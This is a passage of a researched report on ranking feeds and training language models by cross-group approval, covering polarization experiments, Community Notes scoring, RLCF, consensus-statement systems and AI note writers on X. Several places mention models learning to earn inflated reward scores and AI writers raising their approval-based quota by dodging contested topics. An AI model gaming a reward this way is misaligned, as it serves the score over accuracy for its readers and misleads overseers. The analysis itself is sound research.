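The treatment was weaker than one would expect from the length of the experiment. The ranker started on X and Reddit on 5 October and on Facebook on 21 October, barely a week before the pre-election survey opened. Until 21 October, a bug also kept it from working for anyone who visited X through its old address, twitter.com. The researchers changed its rules several times, for example by widening the range of news sources and later filtering out local politics. The ranker also drew on the same pool of posts for every participant,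 whatever their interests.

Diverse Approval, the ranker closest to cross-group approval, was also the only one that significantly reduced time on X. The reduction was half a minute a day, about a sixth of the time participants spent there. The claim that feeds can reduce polarization without reducing engagement therefore has the least support for this ranker.

### Taking hostile posts out of the feed

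The clearest effect on feelings toward opponents comes from an experiment that targeted hostile posts directly. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues altered the X feeds of 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024 for *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025). A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts that expressed at least four counted as polarizing.

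The researchers left the feeds unchanged for the first three days of the ten-day experiment. For the next seven, they moved polarizing posts far down the feed for one group and added extra ones for another, each with its own control group. The table shows the change in warmth toward the other party on a 100-degree thermometer.

| Change to the feed | Exposure to polarizing posts | Warmth in the survey afterwards (95% interval) | Warmth in surveys within the feed |
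|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer polarizing posts | −91.2% | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | +3.24 |
| More polarizing posts | +23.1% | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) | −2.56 |

Chance is a less likely explanation because the two changes had opposite effects. About three-quarters of participants noticed no change in their experience of X, which means few could have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The changes also affected anger and sadness, but only in the surveys within the feed, so these effects probably faded quickly. Measures of engagement did not change significantly.

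Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 degrees with the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found, but the first figure is a change in the gap between ratings of the two parties, and the second is a change in warmth toward the other party alone. Participants also spent different amounts of time on X. Piccardi and colleagues recruited people with political feeds and told them to use X daily in a browser, where they averaged 44 minutes a day. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's participants averaged about three minutes a day on X.

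Northwestern University (2026) describes another experiment by William Brady and colleagues on Bluesky, a smaller network that lets users choose their feed algorithm. For the eight weeks around the 2024 election, they compared an engagement-based feed with a chronological one and with a "diversified extremity" feed, designed to vary how extreme the posts were. The engagement-based feed showed more political content and moral outrage, and it made people worse at judging what others generally do and approve of. The other two feeds exposed people to less contentious content without spoiling their experience of the platform.

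People who see a lot of outrage could become more polarized if they wrongly conclude that most of their opponents are outraged. But they can come to judge more accurately how common outrage is without feeling warmer toward their opponents.

Neither experiment used anyone's approval to choose posts, so they support ranking by cross-group approval only indirectly, and only if posts full of partisan animosity would score poorly on it. Attacks on one party seem more likely to score poorly than posts that encourage distrust of people or institutions in general.

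### Real approval in Facebook's comments

Facebook appears to have tested something closer to the original idea, ranking comments by positive reactions from diverse audiences. Thorburn and Ovadya described the evidence for Nieman Lab in 2023, drawing on internal documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked in 2021. Comments that drew such reactions tended to be better, and users were far less likely to report them as bullying, hateful or an incitement to violence.

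*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) also cites a 2020 internal Facebook study of comment ranking. The study found that content that drew engagement from a politically diverse audience was much better than content with a politically uniform audience. The signs of quality included more respectful and helpful language and less engagement with bullying comments. Some of the paper's researchers work or have worked at large platforms, several of which had built similar measures of audience diversity.

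This evidence is based on what real users did, which the Diverse Approval experiment lacked. But it is about the comments, and nobody appears to have asked whether reading them changed how people felt about the other party. It also comes from the company's own files, with few details of method. *Facebook Feed Ranked Comments AI system*, Meta's public description of comment ranking, lists inputs such as a comment's relevance to the post and its popularity "among all viewers". Neither input measures cross-group approval, but the list is not exhaustive, so Facebook may or may not still use diverse approval.

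Ranking a whole feed by cross-group approval can push down controversial topics, a problem that ranking comments under a single post largely avoids. In *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, a study of 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook, Milli, Thorburn and colleagues found that a simple bridging score could have this effect, though it also raised the quality of the websites at the top of the ranking. Such a feed might make people less hostile by showing them less politics, without helping them argue better. The researchers suggest that bridging may need to compare items within a topic. Diverse Approval did something similar by swapping political and social posts for others of the same broad kind and ensuring that such posts filled at least 15% of the feed.

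### Effects on readers and incentives for writers

These feed experiments all changed what some people saw while the supply of posts stayed nearly the same. A senator whose post dropped 15 places in a few thousand browsers would not have noticed, and had no reason to write differently. The experiments therefore measure how readers respond to a different selection of posts, but the argument for cross-group approval is largely about how a different reward would affect writers.

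A ranking change can matter far more to writers than to readers. Both Jigsaw rankers moved posts by about 30% of the list's length on average, or 15 places in a list of 50. If a whole platform did that, some writers would lose much of their audience. Ovadya and Thorburn mention anecdotal reports from people who write politicians' online messages that they need inflammatory language to compete. Ranking by cross-group approval could reduce that pressure even if it didn't make readers much warmer toward the other party.

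The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team predicts in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that its rankers would have larger effects if a platform adopted them. They reason that the changes would reach phones, less polarized users would share less polarizing material, and journalists and politicians might adapt to the new ranking. These effects are plausible, but the experiment didn't test any of them. Writers might also adapt in ways that raise the score without reducing hostility.

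Piccardi and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much readers' feelings could change in the short run if people wrote differently. The intervention removed nine-tenths of the polarizing posts, which had made up 10.6% of participants' feeds. If most writers on X stopped producing such posts, readers would see much the same feed, and a week of it might add about two degrees of warmth. The effect could grow over months or years, or fade as people got used to the new feed. It could also spread beyond X if politicians who stopped attacking their opponents online also stopped on television.

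To measure the effect on writers, researchers would have to change the ranking for enough of a writer's audience that the writer noticed. Some members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are building open-source ranking software for Bluesky and related apps, which would let users choose such feeds. If many did, researchers could check whether the writers those users read began to write differently.

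A language model in training doesn't need such an audience, because developers can apply the new reward to everything it writes. The small effects on readers are little evidence of how strongly that reward would change the model's writing. But they suggest that even a model that learned to avoid inflammatory rhetoric would only slightly change how its readers feel about their opponents, at least while their other reading stayed the same.

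## How a bridging score can be used as a training reward

Ranking a feed by cross-group approval only selects among existing posts. A model trained on a bridging score would write new text to suit the score. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed this kind of training for Community Notes and named it reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF). They described a design but did not train a model with it. Other researchers have built and tested most parts of the design, usually to choose among a model's drafts rather than to train the model.

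### From ratings to a reward

In Li and colleagues' plan, both people and language models write notes, but only people rate them. Training a model on those ratings would take four steps:

1. Collect ratings together with each rater's history, which gives the rater factor and the rater's leniency.
2. Train a reward model to predict how a particular kind of rater would judge a particular note.
3. For each new draft, predict the ratings of a varied panel and combine them into an expected note intercept.
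4. Adjust the language model so that drafts with a high expected intercept become more likely.

The last step is ordinary training on a reward. Developers often base that reward on simple comparisons by a small group of hired raters, whereas RLCF would base it on the ratings of a whole community and on who usually disagrees with whom.

Li and colleagues suggest predicting individual ratings instead of the final bridging score. This gives the reward model far more training data. By October 2024, contributors had written 1.28 million notes and submitted 78.8 million ratings, according to *Supernotes* (De, Baxter and colleagues, 2024). A real note's score also depends on how many people rated it and who they were. With predicted ratings, developers can score every draft using the same simulated panel of raters. They can also see which side would reject a draft, and replace the intercept with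 another scoring rule without retraining the reward model.

Suppose the reward model predicts a 50% chance that a rater will choose "helpful", a 30% chance of "somewhat helpful" and a 20% chance of "not helpful". The expected rating is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.65. The program then computes the note intercept from the panel's expected ratings, much as Community Notes does from real ratings.

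The makeup of the panel affects the result. If its members' rater factors average zero, and leaving the penalties aside, the intercept is simply an average over the panel:

expected i_n = average of (expected rating − μ − i_u)

A balanced panel stops a large group from outvoting a small one. But a developer who also wanted to require some Helpful ratings from each side, as the platform does, would have to add that requirement to the reward.

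### How the rule changes what the model learns

The choice of rule can change which statement the model is trained to imitate. Suppose group A makes up 70% of the raters and group B 30%. In this example, 95% of A and 10% of B approve of statement X, while 65% of each group approve of statement Y. If each rater must choose one, and those who approve of both or neither choose at random, X wins with 52% of the votes. El and Zou's rejection fine-tuning would then train the model to imitate X and would discard Y.

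Training on a numerical reward works more gradually. If developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the ideal result of training has a simple form:

new probability of a text ∝ starting probability × e^(reward / β)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The table assumes that β is 0.1, that X and Y are the only options, and that the model starts out equally likely to write either. The intercept calculations again use 0.17 for both the baseline and leniency, and they ignore the penalties on large values.

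| Reward | X | Y | Share of Y after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall approval | 0.695 | 0.65 | 39% |
| Note intercept | 0.185 | 0.31 | 78% |
| Lower of the two groups' approval | 0.10 | 0.65 | 99.6% |

Both bridging rules reverse the model's preference, but the minimum has a much stronger effect. A smaller β would strengthen all three effects. An experiment comparing these rewards would therefore need to let each model move equally far from its starting point. Otherwise, a difference in reward scale could be mistaken for a difference in what the rewards favor.

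### Why add a reward for novelty

Li and colleagues expect that a model trained only to maximize the predicted intercept would quickly settle on safe, bland notes. Training makes high-scoring styles more common, so the drafts become more alike, and the model produces fewer of the unusual drafts from which it could learn something better. They suggest also rewarding notes that are new in style, framing or research, with human-written notes as examples. In its simplest form, the reward would be

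total reward = expected i_n + λ × novelty

where λ sets how much novelty counts. Li and colleagues leave open how to measure novelty and how much weight to give it. There is a tension here, because a reward model trained on past notes is least reliable for notes unlike any it has seen. Developers would need new human ratings of the unusual drafts to find out whether they are good or merely strange.

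*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) addresses blandness more directly. Its reward comes from language model judges rather than from raters who disagree. An unhelpful answer gets no reward, however balanced it is, and a helpful answer gets more reward the more balanced its framing is. The trained model outscored every leading model tested on both political balance and consistent helpfulness. RLCF could add a similar helpfulness condition without requiring originality, but it would need a judge that can distinguish careful answers from evasive ones.

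### Supernotes: selecting drafts with a simulated jury

The panel in RLCF follows the design of Supernotes, which De and colleagues built to merge several proposed notes on a post into one. For each post, GPT-4o-mini wrote 100 drafts. The system discarded any that were over 280 characters, contained links that weren't in the original notes, or failed a check for neutral language. A neural network then predicted how each member of a randomly chosen jury would rate the remaining drafts from the text of the post and draft and the rater's factor and leniency. The system selected the draft with the highest intercept.

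The researchers trained and tested the network on 2.1 million real ratings. They found that its predictions had to preserve uncertainty. If every juror has a 60% chance of finding a draft helpful, taking each juror's most likely answer produces unanimous approval. Drawing each rating at random from the predicted probabilities avoids this and reduced the average error in the intercept from 0.16 to 0.09. An error of 0.09 is still large compared with the 0.125 difference between X and Y. On past posts, the jury picked the note with the highest real score 70% of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance. When there were four or more notes, it did so only 49% of the time.

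De and colleagues then asked 42 American adults, split evenly between left and right, to compare Supernotes with the best existing notes on 100 posts. Participants chose the Supernote 75.2% of the time. In a follow-up with 20 people, Supernotes beat randomly chosen drafts by the same language model 61.5% of the time. So the jury's selection helped, but the model's drafting probably accounted for part of the advantage over human notes.

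The jury's predictions were too high, however. The experiment included only posts whose Supernote had a predicted score above 0.40, the threshold for Helpful status. When the researchers calculated intercepts from participants' ratings, Supernotes averaged 0.32 and the existing notes 0.24. Each Supernote had only about five ratings, so the penalty on notes with few ratings may explain some of the shortfall. But because the predictions are imperfect, choosing the highest-scoring of 100 drafts also tends to select ones that the network overrates. A model trained on such predictions could learn to write in ways that earn inflated scores.

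Participants judged how helpful, clear and well sourced the notes were, but the experiment had no independent check of accuracy. De and colleagues suggested that a later version could verify whether the linked sources support a note's claims.

### Consensus statements for small groups

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had already combined predictions of individual approval to choose consensus statements for small groups. They recruited 3,211 people in the United Kingdom and put them in 746 groups. Participants wrote short opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model with 70 billion parameters read a group's opinions and wrote 16 possible consensus statements. A reward model used each person's opinion to predict how much they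 would agree with each statement. The system combined these predictions into a total score for each statement and showed the group the one with the highest score.

The researchers trained the writing model to imitate statements that participants had rated high in quality. They did not filter these examples by agreement, because they wanted the drafts to express a range of positions. The system used predicted agreement only to choose among the drafts.

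More than 70% of the time, groups preferred the resulting statements to those of a model that had only been given instructions. Participants also preferred their favorite model statement to their favorite opinion by another group member 65% of the time, although nobody had written those opinions to win agreement. In 41% of the rounds where a question divided the group, the model produced a statement that every member at least mildly agreed with. The statements also reflected the particular group. When the researchers secretly left out someone's opinion, that person's agreement with the result was about half a point lower on a seven-point scale, but their rating of its quality was not significantly lower.

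Bakker and colleagues also tested whether it mattered if their system combined people's predicted agreement by using the average, the product, or the lowest score. These rules belong to the same family as the p-means, but the system applied them to individuals instead of groups. The choice of rule made no reliable difference to either the average or the lowest agreement that participants reported. In the only comparison that stood out from chance, statements chosen for the highest average got more agreement from the least satisfied person than statements chosen to maximize the lowest score.

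This is the closest anyone seems to have come to switching between X and Y with human participants, and it shows that changing the rule may not change the text. The minimum can reverse a choice only if the drafts differ in who approves of them. In these experiments, a model generated every draft from the whole group's opinions with the aim of reconciling them, and about half of the questions did not divide the group, so there may have been few drafts like X to reject. A model trained to write campaign messages would probably produce more of them.

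### The Habermas Machine

The same line of work led to the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people can reach agreement through free and rational discussion. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

Participants, usually in groups of five, wrote their opinions privately. A language model drafted statements, and a reward model predicted how each person would rank them. The system used these predictions to simulate an election and showed the group the leading statements. Participants ranked these themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system used the criticisms to draft new statements, and the group voted again.

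In 75 groups, an extra participant tried to write a better statement than the machine's for a cash bonus. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators had some training but were not professionals, and the comparison did not include a round of criticism for either side. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but they still got more agreement when the researchers controlled for length. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in how well the two included minority views.

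In three larger samples, participants preferred the statement revised after the criticisms over the first version 64% to 68% of the time. Tessler and colleagues also found that groups became more united after discussion through the machine. The gap between the shares of a group for and against a position grew by about eight percentage points, but it did not change among people who only read and rated each other's opinions. These results concern agreement on policy and do not show that people felt warmer toward their opponents.

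A separate trial with 200 people chosen to represent the British population covered nine questions, including immigration, climate change and Brexit. Group agreement rose again. Opinion shifted in the same direction across the groups on five of the questions but did not move on Brexit.

The simulated election gives every person an equal vote but doesn't require approval across groups. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, an essay on the system, gives the Schulze method as an example of its voting rule. With only two candidates, that method is a simple majority vote, so X would beat Y. The extra attention to minorities seems to have come from the round of criticism. People in the minority made up 29% of divided groups on average. By the researchers' measure of the text, their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. A reward computed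 once for each finished text, as in RLCF, would lack this second stage unless developers added it. Li and colleagues do suggest letting raters explain their ratings in their own words, so that a model could revise a note at once and developers could use the comments in later training.

Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, object that the vote is fair only among the available drafts, and that a language model sets the agenda by writing those drafts through a process nobody can inspect. The essay warns that the reward model may misjudge people who have unusual opinions or write in nonstandard English, in which case a fair voting rule would count the wrong votes. It also warns that in large groups the system might produce short statements that say little. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues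 that AI should support the human relationships on which democratic discussion depends.

The machine also cannot check facts. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that if participants' opinions are ill-informed, its statements may be too. Bakker and colleagues gave a similar warning about their earlier system. Both studies show that a model can find wording that a mixed group will accept, but neither gives evidence that seeking agreement makes the model's writing more truthful.

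### Searching for a fair statement word by word

Blair and Larson bring fairness into the writing itself, without retraining a model. They represent each person by a language model that has been told the person's opinion. The probability this model gives to the next word, or word fragment, serves as an estimate of how well that word suits the person. The score of a whole statement is the total for the person it suits least:

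score = min over people i of Σ log P_i(next word | text so far)

Trying every possible statement would take far too long. One of their methods, beam search, keeps a few of the most promising beginnings, extends each by another word, and again keeps only the best. Looking several words ahead can help because a program that considers only the next word may select a vague one that offends no one, even if a more committed phrase would become acceptable with a qualification later in the sentence.

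Blair and Larson measured how poorly a statement fitted the least satisfied person's model, so lower numbers are better. In the main experiment, beam search averaged 2.87, choosing the best of four ordinary drafts gave 6.35, and the original Habermas Machine's statements scored 15.69. But beam search was optimizing the same quantity the researchers used to judge it, and the Habermas Machine was not.

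Further tests on five other questions, with statements written by Google's Gemma model, show how much this matters. The table compares beam search with choosing the best of 10 or 50 drafts. GPT-4.1 ranked the statements on behalf of each participant, and the last row gives the worst rank each method's statement received. Lower numbers are better in every row.

| Judged by | Beam search | Best of 10 drafts | Best of 50 drafts |
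|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, which also guided the search | 7.84 | 9.03 | 7.43 |
| Llama | 10.16 | 7.67 | 7.58 |
| GPT-4.1, worst rank | 5.07 | 4.33 | 3.33 |

Beam search beat the best of 10 drafts only when the model that guided it also scored the results. Writing 50 drafts and picking one did better on all three measures. No human participants rated any of these statements. In a separate check using 42 people's opinions on abortion, the models' probabilities correlated positively but fairly weakly with how much people agreed with a statement. Searching or training more intensively for the highest predicted approval is of little use if the predictions are this rough.

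### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) changes the training objective itself, because a single reward model averages the preferences of everyone who supplied ratings. In one experiment, most raters wanted film reviews to be positive and a minority wanted them to be short. A model trained on the combined ratings wrote very positive text but did not keep it short.

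They also prove that this kind of averaging has a cost. For a given group, let η be its share of the ratings and ε a measure of how distinctive its preferences are. Compared with a model trained for that group alone, the shared model falls short by at least

c × ε × (1 − η)

where c depends on technical features of the training. The guaranteed loss is therefore largest for small groups with unusual preferences. Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, but it does not mean that another objective could satisfy everyone. When two groups want different things, no single model can match the ideal model of each.

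Their alternative first sorts the raters into groups according to their preferences and trains a reward model for each group. It then trains the language model to maximize the average reward of whichever group is worst off:

maximize the minimum of (average reward in group 1, …, average reward in group k)

As before, a penalty limits how far the model can drift. Chakraborty and colleagues report that this method outperformed existing ones on two small language models.

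The objective resembles Remesh's minimum, but it averages each group's approval over all of a model's output before taking the minimum, while Remesh takes the minimum for each statement. Suppose one model writes X half the time and its mirror image, approved by 10% of A and 95% of B, the other half. Its average approval is 52.5% in each group. A second model always writes statements that half of each group approves of, so its average is 50%. Training for the worst-off group would favor the first model, which alternates between partisan messages. If the reward were the lower approval rate for each text, the first model would get 0.10 and the second 0.50. To reward cross-group approval itself, developers have to take the minimum for each text before they average.

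Methods that compare groups' rewards must also put them on a common scale, because a reward model trained on comparisons learns only the differences between scores. Adding ten points to every score for group A would not change the model's predictions, but it could make group B appear to be the worst off. Bridging scores have a practical advantage because approval rates already share a scale, from 0% to 100%.

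More recent work looks at the data behind the objective. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) compares models trained on five versions of one dataset that resolve disagreement among raters differently. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) concerns whose preferences to collect when developers can't ask everyone. It gives priority to people whose preferences an AI system predicts badly or to whom the developers assign more importance, and uses the AI's predictions for the rest. Using human answers to correct the bias in those predictions barely changed average results but improved them at the low end. RLCF would face the same difficulty with kinds of raters who seldom rate notes, because large errors in predicting their views could have little effect on the reward model's average accuracy. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based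 Alignment* (2026) is a theoretical study of what training on preferences can guarantee to each group.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have trained one copy of a persuasive model on engagement and another on cross-group approval, then compared how often each deceives. The central claim about this reward, that it would make persuasive models more honest, is therefore untested.

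Existing studies cover parts of the question. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a model partly on "love" reactions, which users gave to about one message in a thousand. Some of these reactions rewarded unsafe answers, and filtering them out of the data reduced the resulting bias only slightly. The study did not train a version on approval from opposing groups. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trained a system under the name RLCF, but its reward came from citations of scientific papers. Citations measure how the research community as a whole receives a paper, whether or not the people citing it usually disagree, so the results provide little evidence about Li and colleagues' proposal.

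El and Zou's experiment would be fairly easy to adapt, since their training runs were short and cheap. Researchers could replace the audience of 20 mixed characters with two politically opposed groups. They could then train one copy of the model on messages that win a majority, another on messages with the highest approval from whichever group approves of them less, and a third, as a control, on messages chosen at random. People with access to the source documents could check all three models' messages for false claims.

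Researchers could also run each version twice, showing raters the source document in only one of the runs. If invented details became rarer whenever raters had the document, and requiring approval from both groups instead of a majority made little difference, then access to evidence would matter more for honesty than disagreement among raters. If cross-group approval reduced partisan distortions even without the document, that would support the idea that opponents catch each other's errors.

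## What happened when language models wrote for cross-group approval

Since September 2025, developers have been able to connect language models to Community Notes, and people rate the models' notes under the same rules as human ones. By June 2026, an AI writer operated by X was producing more than half of all notes that reached Helpful status. Raters seem to like AI notes at least as much as human notes on the same posts. But nobody appears to have published an expert check of a representative sample of AI notes, so there is much better evidence about their approval than about their accuracy.

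### Fewer ratings, but slightly better ones

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, report on an AI note writer they ran on X from November 2025 to January 2026. One language model, Grok-4-fast, searched the web and X for evidence, with instructions to look for sources on the left, center and right. Another, GPT-5-mini, decided whether the post needed a note and wrote it. Its prompt told it not to invent facts and to aim for notes that people with different viewpoints would find helpful. Li and Bakker asked for cross-group approval in this prompt and did not train the writer on ratings or bridging scores.

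The AI writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and human contributors wrote 1,332 notes on about half of the same posts. Li and Bakker analyzed 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people. The AI notes reached Helpful status less often than the human notes (13.07% vs. 18.02%), and they also reached Not Helpful status less often (1.12% vs. 4.13%).

Timing explains much of the first difference. X gave AI writers access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write a note as soon as they saw the post. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The median human note received 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the median AI note.

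Community Notes penalizes notes with few ratings, so two equally popular notes can get different statuses. Suppose one note has 51 ratings and another has 22, and both average 0.5 after the program subtracts the baseline and the raters' leniency. If the penalty works like ten extra ratings of zero, roughly its size in the 2022 version, the first note scores 25.5 / 61 = 0.42 and passes the threshold of 0.40, while the second scores 11 / 32 = 0.34 and falls below it.

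Among notes with at least 30 ratings, the gap nearly disappeared: 27.9% of the AI notes and 27.0% of the human notes were Helpful. This comparison could also mislead, because it includes only notes that attracted attention. Li and Bakker therefore recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18.

That advantage is small, and it shrinks to 0.019 when the analysis allows for differences between posts. It is also based on only about eight ratings per note. With so few ratings, only 2.40% of the AI notes and 1.89% of the human notes reached the threshold, a difference that could be due to chance. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, they gave both the same rating 71.0% of the time, preferred the AI note 15.8% of the time, and preferred the human note 13.2% of the time.

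### An advantage that shrinks toward the extremes

Li and Bakker also estimated how the AI advantage varied with raters' politics. They counted ratings as 1, 0.5 or 0, as Community Notes does, and fitted a model that allows for differences between individual notes and raters. For a rater with factor f, the model puts the AI notes' advantage at

advantage = 0.104 − 0.087 f − 0.190 f²

In these data, negative factors go with left-leaning ratings and positive factors with right-leaning ones.

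| Rater factor | Advantage of AI notes |
|---|---|
| −1.0 | 0.00 |
| −0.5 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.10 |
| +0.5 | 0.01 |
| +1.0 | −0.17 |

The squared term makes the advantage shrink toward both extremes, and the other term makes it shrink faster on the right. The advantage reaches zero at about −1.0 on the left and about 0.55 on the right. Beyond 0.55, the model predicts that raters prefer human notes, although the figures for extreme raters depend heavily on the curve's assumed shape. A simpler version with three groups gives similar results, with an advantage of 0.095 among left-leaning raters, 0.098 among neutral raters and 0.012 among right-leaning raters.

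Li and Bakker conclude that raters across the political spectrum rated AI notes more positively than human notes. Their simple averages support this, since right-leaning raters found the average AI note helpful 73.1% of the time and the average human note 67.5% of the time. But most of that difference disappears in the statistical model.

A bridging score can therefore rise when only one side becomes noticeably more favorable. With equal numbers of raters at −0.5 (left) and +0.5 (right), the formula gives ratings for an AI note that are 0.100 higher from the left and 0.013 higher from the right. Ignoring penalties, the note intercept averages the two groups, so it rises by about 0.06, and nearly nine-tenths of that increase comes from the left. Under the lowest-rate rule, the AI note's score would rise by only 0.013.

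Raters can attach reasons to their ratings. They credited the AI notes with good sources more often than the human notes (58.2% against 51.2%) and criticized the AI notes less often as argumentative or biased (15.4% against 22.3%). The AI notes' sources also scored slightly higher on an outside index of news sites' quality (0.787 against 0.752 on a scale from 0 to 1).

The most common complaint that set AI notes apart from human ones was that the post did not need a note. Raters gave this reason in 36.6% of critical ratings of AI notes and 25.7% of critical ratings of human notes, often because the note's writer had taken a joke or an opinion literally. They chose "incorrect" about equally often, in 24.0% of critical ratings for AI notes and 22.6% for human notes. The tag reflects what raters believed, and earlier research on health notes suggests that many raters do not check the sources.

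### Why a larger study favored the AI notes

*AI Writers on Community Notes*, by the American think tank R Street, covers 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026. AI accounts, of which there were 24, wrote 31,464 of them. The AI notes reached Helpful status 18.0% of the time, compared with 8.9% for the human notes, which is the reverse of Li and Bakker's result.

The choice of posts probably accounts for much of the difference. Li and Bakker looked at human notes on posts that users had flagged and that the note's writer had judged misleading. Those notes also succeeded 18.0% of the time. R Street counted human notes on every kind of post, including ones that few people saw. In 17.6% of the human notes it counted, the writer said the post was not misleading. AI writers cannot submit such notes, and X does not display them. Excluding them would raise the human success rate in R Street's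 count to about 11%.

R Street also calculated a "verdict success rate", the share of notes with a verdict that were rated Helpful. It was 88.8% for AI notes and 68.5% for human notes. R Street treats this rate as a measure of quality, but only 20% of the AI notes and 13% of the human notes had a verdict. The rest include notes that Community Notes held back because the ratings split along political lines. A writer who produced a few popular notes and hundreds of divisive ones could therefore have a high verdict success rate.

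The AI notes also did better on political subjects, where 15.8% reached Helpful status compared with 5.7% of human notes. R Street did not compare notes on the same posts, so the models may have written more acceptable notes about politics or picked easier political claims. AI notes also needed fewer ratings, with 304 for each one that became Helpful compared with 908 for human notes.

### The writer that X runs

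In May 2026, Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported that eight AI contributors, which it described as anonymous bots, had written 50.3% of the visible notes in the first three weeks of the month. A paper that Miller and colleagues published in September, on a system called the Community Writer, revealed that X had been running most of them. Miller and colleagues work for X. They designed the writer, operate the system that judges its notes, and carried out the evaluation described here.

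The Community Writer works in four stages:

1. It collects posts on which users have asked for a note or otherwise signaled doubt. A model then predicts which posts are likely to get a Helpful note, using their content, their popularity and the author's history. In the largest stream of posts, only 17.1% passed this stage.
2. Two versions of Grok research the remaining posts, and each can write up to three drafts or decline. One is the general model Grok 4.20 with a detailed prompt. The other, CN Grok, has had extra training on Community Notes data. A small model called ClaimOpinion picks the best draft from each, judging whether it addresses the post's claims without adding opinion.
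3. Filters reject drafts that seem unlikely to succeed. One is another specially trained Grok model that predicts whether a note will become Helpful. A second compares the draft with 100 recent Helpful notes and 100 recent failures. A third compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited sources, for example to see whether a supposedly old photograph really appears in the source.
4. After submission, the system checks each note's ratings every 60 seconds and deletes notes that are unlikely to become Helpful. It looks at how many raters on the left, in the center and on the right approve, and at the reasons they give. It can delete a note after only three ratings if the prediction is confident enough.

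Few drafts make it through this process. In four weeks of June 2026, counting second attempts and revisions separately, the system drafted notes for about 240,000 posts. It submitted notes on about 40,000 of them and earned Helpful status on about 3,600, or 1.5% of the posts it had drafted notes for. Most of the filters screen drafts by their likely reception. The clearest exception is the screenshot filter, which compares the note with its evidence.

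In the same four weeks, the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of Helpful notes, while its notes received 22% of all ratings. Its Helpful notes received 55% of all views of Helpful notes, partly because they appeared early. The models also extended the system to posts that people had not written notes for. Among posts with a Helpful note, 42% had proposed notes only from AI, and 30% had them only from humans.

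The low share of ratings partly reflects the deletions, which stop weak notes from collecting more ratings. Deletion can also inflate a writer's success rate if an analysis leaves out the deleted notes. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, reports that about 9% of the X accounts' notes became Helpful, counting deleted notes. That rate was similar to those of other leading AI writers and worse than those of some of the most prolific human writers. In September, X's six accounts wrote 55% of the notes that became Helpful and more than 90% of the notes by AI writers.

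Miller and colleagues say that the Community Writer uses the same public interface as everyone else and is subject to the same limits. DiResta points out that X still has advantages because it runs its own models and does not pay for access to Grok or to posts on X. An outside developer would struggle to afford so many drafts. The Community Writer's large share therefore reflects the number of notes it drafts as well as the quality of each one.

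### A quota that rewards approval

X limits how many notes an AI writer can submit each day. The limit depends mainly on the writer's recent hit rate:

hit rate = (Helpful notes − Not Helpful notes) / all notes

The total includes undecided and deleted notes, although one version of the calculation excludes undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings. The limit rises much faster than the hit rate. The last column of the table shows how many more Helpful than Not Helpful notes a writer would produce each day if it wrote up to its limit and kept the same hit rate.

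| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day | Helpful minus Not Helpful, per day |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 50 | 5 |
| 15% | 200 | 30 |
| 20% | 500 | 100 |

Raising the hit rate from 10% to 20% allows ten times as many notes and increases the last column twentyfold. Other rules slow sudden growth and cut the quota to two notes a day if eight of a writer's last ten verdicts are Not Helpful.

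The quota lets developers submit more notes if they choose models, prompts and filters that win cross-group approval. This puts pressure on developers similar to the pressure training puts on a language model, although the quota does not change the model's parameters. The quota formula does not include accuracy or the importance of the post. New writers must also pass tests for working links, abusive language and ClaimOpinion scores before raters see their notes, but none of these tests checks whether a note is true.

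A writer can raise its hit rate by avoiding contested subjects. Suppose a writer has a 20% hit rate on simple factual errors, which gives it a quota of 500 notes a day. If it then devotes half its notes to disputed election claims, where its hit rate is only 4%, its overall rate falls to 12% and its quota to 110, even if every election note is accurate. The stage that picks posts for the Community Writer tends to have a similar effect, since it favors posts where a note is likely to pass.

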